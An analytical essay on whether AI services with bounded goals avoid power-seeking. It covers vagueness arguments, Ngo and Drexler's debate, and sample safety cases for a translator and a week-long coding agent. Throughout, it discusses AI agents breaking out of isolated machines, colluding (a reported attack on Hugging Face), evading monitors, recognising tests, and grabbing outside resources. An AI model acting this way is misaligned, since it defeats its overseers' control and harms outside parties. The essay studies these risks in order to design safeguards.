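| Horizon too short to gain power | Translation | Bank balance, cancer deaths; the other two vary | A day of trading | Yes, often a great deal | Tests can only show that the line is nearer |
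| Saturation within the resources supplied | Translation, expense claim, bug repair | Bank balance, cancer deaths | A bug with no honest repair | Yes, in both directions | Yes for the score, with difficulty for the learned objective |

The lines classify the translation and the cancer deaths the same way but differ on some of the cases between them. They differ partly because they serve different purposes, since a system that would never deceive its trainers might still cheat a supplier. The lines that refer only to an objective's content seem fairly stable, but they don't identify when taking resources is worthwhile. The horizon line does, but it seems to shift as systems improve.

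### One more file, one more day, one more customer

A defender of bounded services could look for a sixth line, but an old puzzle suggests that no search will succeed. The ancient Greeks asked how many grains of sand make a heap, given that a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Philosophers call such puzzles sorites arguments, from the Greek word for heap. Applied to AI services, the argument runs as follows:

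1. A system that looks after one file has a bounded task.
2. If a system that looks after some number of files has a bounded task, so does a system that looks after one more.
3. Therefore a system that looks after every file in the world has a bounded task.

The same steps lead from an objective that ends today to one that ends in a thousand years, and from serving one customer to serving everybody alive. They also work in reverse: an objective that covers everybody's health is world-directed, and leaving out one person doesn't change that. If we keep leaving people out, we eventually have to call a system that treats a single patient world-directed. The two directions lead to contradictory conclusions, so the reasoning can't show that every task is bounded or that none is.

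Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. On his view, step 2 is false for one particular number of files. He thinks we can know a word applies to a case only if it also applies to very similar cases, which still allows us to know that it applies in clear cases.

In Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making that word precise. "A sentence translator has a bounded task" meets this standard. "A transport planner has a bounded task" may be true on some of these ways and false on others, which would make it neither true nor false. Step 2 is false on Fine's account too, because every acceptable way of making the word precise puts the boundary somewhere.

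Others treat truth as a matter of degree. In Dorothy Edgington's version, a conclusion can fall short of complete truth by as much as the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Suppose step 2 stands for a thousand claims, one for each extra file, and each falls short by 0.001. The shortfalls add up to 1, so the conclusion can be completely false even though every claim is almost perfectly true.

On each of these accounts, the sentence translator has a bounded task and the caretaker of all the world's files doesn't, so the word "bounded" is still useful despite the sorites argument. But the argument does count against treating an unclear case like a clear one because the difference between them is small. Drexler would be reasoning this way if he inferred that a transport planner is safe because a translator is.

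The incentive to take resources isn't vague in this way. Suppose taking over a second computer would lower a booking system's score by 40 points but raise it by 0.1 points for each customer served. The system would break even with 400 customers and gain with 401, so it is false that one more customer never makes the computer worth taking. A designer may not know these two numbers, but would then be uncertain about the computer's effects on the score, not about the meaning of a word.

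### Three complaints that need different answers

People who say that the scale has no sharp line may be making any of three complaints.

One problem is that the word "bounded" is vague, but a stipulated cutoff can solve this. A company could rule that a service is bounded only if its objective ends within 24 hours, just as a country can set the voting age at eighteen without claiming that a citizen's judgement changes overnight. The rule would be arbitrary near the limit, but everybody could apply it.

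Even if every term were precise, the scale would still have several dimensions. A room thermostat with a fifty-year objective reaches further in time than a trading agent with a one-day objective, but the trading agent's objective covers more of the world. A rule can deal with this by setting a limit for each dimension, such as 24 hours, one client's records and a fixed budget. Such a rule does not produce a single ranking of all objectives, but a designer may not need one. Adding another measure, such as levels of goal complexity, would not produce that ranking either.

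A separate complaint is that the dangerous point moves. A 24-hour rule can be precise and concern only one dimension, yet become unsafe when a better system can do in five hours what once took 25. No wording or limit fixes this permanently, so whoever sets the rule would have to keep measuring what systems can do.

Drexler's argument is most vulnerable to the last of these. He is right that greater intelligence doesn't widen a translator's goal, and a day of trading ends at the close however capable the trader is. But a more capable trader can get outside resources sooner and do more with them. For tasks that more resources would improve, the incentive to acquire them can therefore grow with capability even if the objective stays fixed.

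### Whether limited goals are the exception

All these lines assume that a system could have an objective on the harmless side. Some writers on AI risk doubt that this is likely, because they think limited goals are rare among the goals a highly capable system could have. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers who discussed broadly-scoped goals, called this reasoning circular in the comments under *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*.

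He was answering another commenter, who had concluded that the vast majority of possible goals for a superintelligent system would lead to catastrophe. The commenter reasoned that people had described many such goals, and every one seemed to lead to disaster when spelled out in detail. One of the goals people designed to avoid this, placing a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else, also failed on inspection.

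Ngo replied that the strawberry example shows only that nobody knows how to write "put this strawberry on that plate" as a simple score over states of the world that a superintelligent maximiser could safely pursue. He is a general intelligence himself, and he could adopt that goal without causing a catastrophe. Nobody knows how to build a simple world-spanning score into an advanced AI either, so he saw no reason to treat that kind of goal as the normal one. He objected to assuming that goals are "by default unbounded and consequentialist", meaning that they rank actions by results without limit, and then concluding that other goals are very hard to get.

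He named coherence theorems as one thing that could keep the argument from being circular. Some writers take these mathematical results to show that any sufficiently rational agent behaves as if it were maximising a score. If the theorems supported unlimited goals in particular, they would be independent evidence for the argument. Ngo thought that critics had raised many unanswered objections to this use of the theorems. One reason for doubt is Rohin Shah's example of a twitching robot, which maximises a score perfectly while doing nothing of interest.

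The other commenter denied that Ngo's own case showed much. The commenter imagined Ngo waking up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet, where slow-witted aliens ordered him to put a berry on a plate. If he could easily overpower them and rescue his friends on Earth, he would do that instead. On this view, Ngo can safely move strawberries because his wider aims fit well enough with those of the people around him, not because his goals are limited.

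The robot story does weaken Ngo's example. A person who puts a strawberry on a plate has many other aims, so the example doesn't show what a system with only a limited goal would be like. But the story gives the robot the rescue as a second aim from the start. It therefore shows only that an agent with wide aims may abandon a small task, when the dispute was over whether an agent must have wide aims.

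The reply to the charge of circularity was tentative. The commenter didn't think the argument assumed unlimited goals, but allowed that it might, and admitted to having thought about the question less than Ngo had. The commenter also conceded that later work on limited goals and on penalties for side effects had made such goals look "not-totally-impossible". The commenter's main defence, about the burden of proof, was that someone who knows nothing about a distant planet can still be confident that its surface doesn't match one particular map, because the map is one possibility among so many. By the same reasoning, someone equally ignorant about future AI should expect its goals to fall outside the small set of harmless ones.

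That comparison works only if the harmless region is small, and Ngo thought people understood goals far too poorly to say that it is. He also borrowed an answer from Ben Garfinkel, who observed that almost all possible ways to put a car together leave out the steering wheel. We can infer little about real cars from this, because manufacturers don't choose designs at random. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also states the case for AI catastrophe in terms of "a wide variety of goals", which can leave plenty of room for harmless ones.

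A better argument for wide goals would start from how training works. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a related point about two common accounts of disaster, in which a system either deceives its trainers or maximises reward. Both accounts assume that trained systems will plan by comparing consequences, and the post argues that the usual arguments for this assumption are unconvincing.

Carlsmith offers the kind of reason needed to answer Ngo's charge, a claim about learning that doesn't depend on counting possible goals. In *Scheming AIs*, he suggests that goals don't come with time limits by default, much as Ngo and colleagues did in their argument from simplicity. On the other side, he argues that training penalises a long-term goal whenever the system gives up reward now to pursue it. He also warns that many people who work on AI safety care about the very distant future themselves, and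 may too readily assume that any intelligent system that reflects on its goals would come to do the same.

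## Safety arguments that do without a sharp line

A company that wants to release a translation service has to show that this one service is acceptably safe in one setting. It can do so without settling how rare limited goals are or exactly where bounded tasks end. Engineers call a documented argument of this kind a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

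In 2024, Anthropic sketched what such arguments might look like for AI. It adopted a definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute, under which a safety case concerns "a given application in a given environment". Anthropic expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages and thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably out of reach. It wanted a clear argument that other people could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. This approach suits a scale without a sharp line, because each case covers one application and can accept a low risk instead of requiring none. For example, a case for a sentence translator can be made without deciding whether a transport planner's objective counts as world-directed.

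After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A safety case for an AI service therefore needs its own premises.

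### A condition that is enough

Drexler's argument needs only a condition that is enough for safety, even if many safe services fail to meet it. The definition of "bounded" therefore doesn't have to sort every service correctly.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, a system gains from outside resources only if some plan that uses them scores higher than its best plan without them, U(b) > u. A developer can list features, such as a short horizon and a score that has already stopped rising, and argue that no service with all of them has such a plan. The developer doesn't have to show that every service without these features is dangerous.

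This also answers the argument about adding one more file. If the list allows up to 1,000 files, a service that manages 1,001 needs a different safety argument, but that doesn't imply the extra file made it dangerous. However, a strict list covers few services, so it can't support Drexler's premise that essentially all practical tasks are bounded.

### A safety case for a translator

Suppose a city council wants an AI system to translate residents' letters into English. A short argument that the system won't seek resources or influence beyond its task might go as follows.

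1. Each run takes one letter, returns one translation and ends. The council runs a fixed copy that keeps no memory between letters.
2. The system has no tools and no network connection, so the translation is its only effect on the world.
3. The developers scored its translations against good reference translations and deducted points for computing. Nothing that a reader did later affected the score.
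4. Doubling the computing for each letter doesn't noticeably improve the translations.
5. The system has learned no aim that a wrong translation would serve.
6. Therefore the system has no use for more resources, and no reason to slant a letter.

Anyone can check the first four premises by reading the design or running a simple trial. The argument depends mostly on the fifth, because a translator with no tools can still influence the people who read its output. An officer who reads a softened complaint about a landlord may decide not to inspect the building. Running separate copies without memory stops them from planning together, but a hundred copies of one system could still slant a hundred letters the same way.

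The evidence needed depends on the system. For a small network trained only on pairs of sentences, the training history provides much of the evidence. A general-purpose language model that the council has merely instructed to translate has learned far more, so testers would have to check directly for slanted translations. They could plant letters whose mistranslation would serve some wider aim, such as a petition to close the data centre that runs the system, and ask bilingual readers to compare the translations with the originals.

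Such tests can put a numerical limit on the rate of slanted translations. If n independent tests find none, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 30,000 clean tests, the limit is one letter in 10,000. A council that receives 500 letters a day could still get a slanted one every 20 days, so whether the limit is low enough depends on what a single bad letter could do. The calculation assumes that the planted letters resemble real ones and that the system can't tell them apart. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to block models that do so beyond set thresholds.

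Outsiders could check the premise about learned aims too. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, will examine four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not give them an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
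- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The council's case would need versions of at least the first two claims. Six people will work on the assessment for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

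### Choosing a margin

A coding agent that works for a week has tools, memory and time, so, unlike the translator, it is not a clear case. Its developers can instead use the earlier formula, H > T + c/g, to estimate the point at which acquiring outside resources would become worthwhile, and keep the agent well short of it.

Suppose an agent has 168 hours (one week) to move a public library's catalogue to a new database. Testers estimate that breaking into an outside computer would take the agent 100 hours (T) and lose it 200 points (c) through neglected work and penalties. The computer would add 2 points an hour (g) if the agent is short of computing power, but only 0.5 if the library has supplied plenty. The table gives the threshold for three designs, first using the testers' estimate and then assuming the agent is actually two or three times as good at breaking in as they estimated, which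 divides both T and c by the same factor.

| Design | Outcomes count for | Threshold as estimated | If the agent is twice as good | If it is three times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score for the week, little computing | 168 hours | 200 hours | 100 hours | 67 hours |
| One score for the week, plenty of computing | 168 hours | 500 hours | 250 hours | 167 hours |
| A separate score each day, little computing | 24 hours | 200 hours | 100 hours | 67 hours |

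An outside computer doesn't help the agent as long as the break-even threshold is longer than the time that counts toward its score. The first design meets this condition if the testers' estimate of the agent's ability is right, but fails if the agent is twice as good as they thought. Supplying more computing still works if the agent is twice as good, but narrowly fails if it is three times as good. Scoring each day separately works best, since the agent would have to be more than eight times as good as estimated before an outside computer improved its score. This holds only if work on one day can't raise the next day's score, which is hard to arrange when the days build on one another.

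The margin is smaller for a resource that completes the task immediately, such as a stolen copy of the answers. The agent has a reason to take it if it can do so before the day ends. If the agent is four times as able as estimated, the break-in takes 25 hours, which is too long. At five times, it takes 20. The daily design therefore tolerates underestimating the agent's ability by a factor of about four, not eight.

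There is no general rule for how large the allowance should be, but existing measurements suggest that a factor of two is too small. The top of METR's range for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about three and a half times its main estimate. Users may also give a model better tools after testing ends.

OpenAI has used an allowance of this sort without putting a number on it, in effect setting its safeguards by the upper end of what its models might be able to do. In August 2026, it required its strictest security for all work involving its Astra models because it had decided that they "may have a critical level of cyber capability". It paused a significant number of jobs until it could move them to safer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

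### A safety case for a week-long coding agent

A case for the library's agent could combine these limits:

1. The developers score each day's work that evening, and no later result changes the score.
2. The library supplies enough computing that doubling it barely improves the result.
3. The agent works on a copy of the catalogue, on a machine with no live internet access, and library staff install the finished version.
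4. If the agent finds that part of the job is impossible, it can say so without losing points.
5. Outside resources would come too late to help it, even if it could get them four times as fast as the tests suggest.
6. A separate program watches the whole run and can pause it.
7. Therefore the agent has no worthwhile use for outside resources, and staff would probably catch an attempt to take them.

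Letting the agent report that a job is impossible removes the incentive that probably lay behind the July attack on Hugging Face. But the argument depends mostly on the premise about timing, which requires evidence about how quickly the agent could break out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to get onto the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents that they aren't supposed to reach. A failed attempt is stronger evidence when the attackers are more capable than the agent that the library will use. If a much more capable system spent weeks attacking the library's machine without success, the allowance for error would have some experimental support.

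The case also assumes that the agent behaves the same way throughout the week. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it suspended access. A model that keeps working for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the chance is 0.1% in each hour and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one unwanted action in a week is about 15%.

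The hours probably aren't independent, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training them on this skill helped. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the entire run, can pause it and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. The library's case would therefore need evidence from week-long runs, since a thousand clean ten-minute runs would provide little evidence about behavior on the fifth day.

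Several safeguards together help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If the isolated machine fails once in 100 attempts and the monitor misses one attempt in 10, both fail once in 1,000 attempts, provided the failures are unrelated. But a model that is good at finding holes in an isolated machine may also be good at hiding from a monitor, and the figure could then be close to one in 100.

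### Putting services together

Both cases cover a single service, but companies will connect many. Drexler argues that a set of bounded services doesn't automatically amount to one large maximiser. There is no standard way to add up the objectives of separate agents, and game theory includes cases where rational agents reach an outcome that all of them would prefer to change. Services can also compete or criticise one another, which a client may well want. A client can ask one service to assess a rival's proposal, which wouldn't be possible if the two were really a single agent.

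These points refute the claim that any collection of services must behave like one maximiser, though some collections still could. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a system as agent-like as the ones he warns against, and that agent-like behaviour could also emerge by accident, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ones.

Components with task-scoped objectives could easily combine into a system whose objective reaches further. Suppose an online shop uses separate services to find products, write descriptions, set prices and answer customers, and each service i has a score Uᵢ(oᵢ) that depends only on its own output. The owner then adds a coordinating program that tries different versions of the four services and keeps the combination that earns the most profit, P(w(o₁, o₂, o₃, o₄)). One version of the description service exaggerates slightly and sells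 more, so the program keeps it, although exaggerating did not raise that service's own score. The combined system now has the reach of P, which includes customers and rivals.

A safety case for the shop therefore has to treat the coordinator as a separate service, and probably the riskiest one. It also has to set limits on all the agents combined. A thousand agents with $20 each can spend $20,000, and a thousand short runs can add up to a long project if each leaves notes for the next.

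Drexler lists conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier: few participants, a scheme that can succeed with only some of them, shared histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that everybody can observe. The July attack met most of these conditions. The agents were working on the same set of problems, exchanged messages over many rounds, and needed only some of their number to join in. There were many of them, but that alone did not prevent cooperation. Drexler's remedies are to use systems with different knowledge and roles, and to run fixed copies without memory. The council's translator can use both remedies, but the library's agent needs memory to keep track of what it changed on earlier days.

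### Whether the work divides

Drexler's safeguards work best when people can split a large job into small ones. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that people can often do this. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people at most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

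His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on his conversations, reading and general knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would share that understanding. He objected to the requirement that people specify or understand what each part of an AI system does, not to systems with many parts. Systems that learn their own internal organisation were already beating ones that people had designed. He pointed out that without that requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

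Ngo also expected developers to train general agents by letting them act freely in simulated worlds. Companies might use these agents as services, but he thought their objectives wouldn't be bounded as Drexler predicted. Drexler replies that curiosity and imitation can teach human-like skills without human-like life goals. He concedes that such training has special risks, citing XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. That objective involves holding the user's attention, even if each reply is harmless.

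Experience since then supports parts of both views. Developers now use one general-purpose model for translation, programming and much else, which fits Ngo's prediction that services with similar needs would merge. OpenAI's long-running models also work on "difficult, open-ended problems" in a single continuous run, without people first dividing the work among specialists. But OpenAI surrounds these models with separate monitors, reviews and permissions, which is close to the arrangement of workers and critics that Drexler recommends. Because a single run can now cover a whole task, a developer making a safety case often can't rely on each part having a small job, and has to limit the time, budget and access of the whole run.

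The dispute remains open for the service that coordinates the others. Ngo thought this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and very long episodes to carry out complicated plans. He guessed that Drexler would want to divide it into bounded services too, and that their real disagreement was about how well the divided version would compete with an undivided one. Nobody seems to have compared the two on a task as large as managing a company.

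### Who makes the strategic decisions

Drexler argues that senior decision makers will probably choose to keep the coordinating role even if a machine could do it better. Some decisions, such as launching a defensive missile or making a fast trade, have to happen too quickly for people, and competition will push these towards AI. Strategic decisions take longer, and their quality matters more. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can choose among them in moments. A strategy can also include fast reactions planned in advance. Drexler points out that the United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, though the strategy includes very swift strikes.

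Ngo disagrees, arguing that once a chief executive can't improve on the AI system's advice, there is no reason to have a chief executive. The company may then give a single system an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler explains why executives would want to keep their jobs, but owners decide whether they do. Shareholders would have a reason to remove an executive who they believed added only delay and salary costs.

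OpenAI's rules for its own training runs follow Drexler's division fairly closely. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, its guidelines propose that several senior people review each safety case and that each can veto the run. They also hold the people in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. Emergency stops are partly automatic. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system in which a monitoring model can trigger a halt that takes effect within 35 seconds, and every agentic research job needs an approved safety justification. But OpenAI is one company managing an unusual danger soon after two incidents, and a retailer choosing suppliers may see less reason for vetoes.

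Evidence from other firms is thin. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks contain very little management work, though they classify 88% of management work as digital. Legal work is 70% digital but makes up only 0.3% of the benchmark examples. Developers have therefore hardly tested agents on strategic work, whose results are hard to check. These figures describe benchmarks, not what companies do, so they only weakly support Drexler's prediction. Still, the difficulty of checking results gives owners a reason to be cautious about handing over strategic work.

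### The pull of money

According to a later objection to Drexler, even if bounded services could do all the productive work in an economy, someone who only wants more dollars in a bank account would still prefer an agent that earns them with almost no supervision, whether or not it produces anything useful. Such an agent could profit from other people's mistakes, loopholes, or fees that nobody notices.

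If the agent really earned more, its share of the economy could grow without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose two funds of equal size reinvest all their profits. One uses bounded services and waits for a person to approve each deal, and it grows by 1% a month. The other simply tells an agent to make money, and it grows by 3% a month. After five years, the second fund would hold about three quarters of their combined money. Its owner might be happy with the result, while the people harmed by the agent's methods might have no say.

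The real shops run by AI agents don't yet show this advantage, since they struggled to make a reliable profit even with people helping. Newer models have multiplied their starting money many times over in simulations, so the advantage may come. The strength of the pressure also depends on who pays for the damage. If the owner of the second fund usually got caught and had to compensate everyone the agent cheated, waiting for a person's approval might be more profitable.

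Safety can be a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow the release of its models, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training. It accepted this delay, for a time, only after its agents had attacked another company. A small firm with a working sales agent faces the more ordinary temptation to score the agent on revenue instead of accurate product descriptions. The agent would keep the same model, tools and budget, but its old safety case would no longer apply, because the premise that nothing a customer does affects the score would be false.
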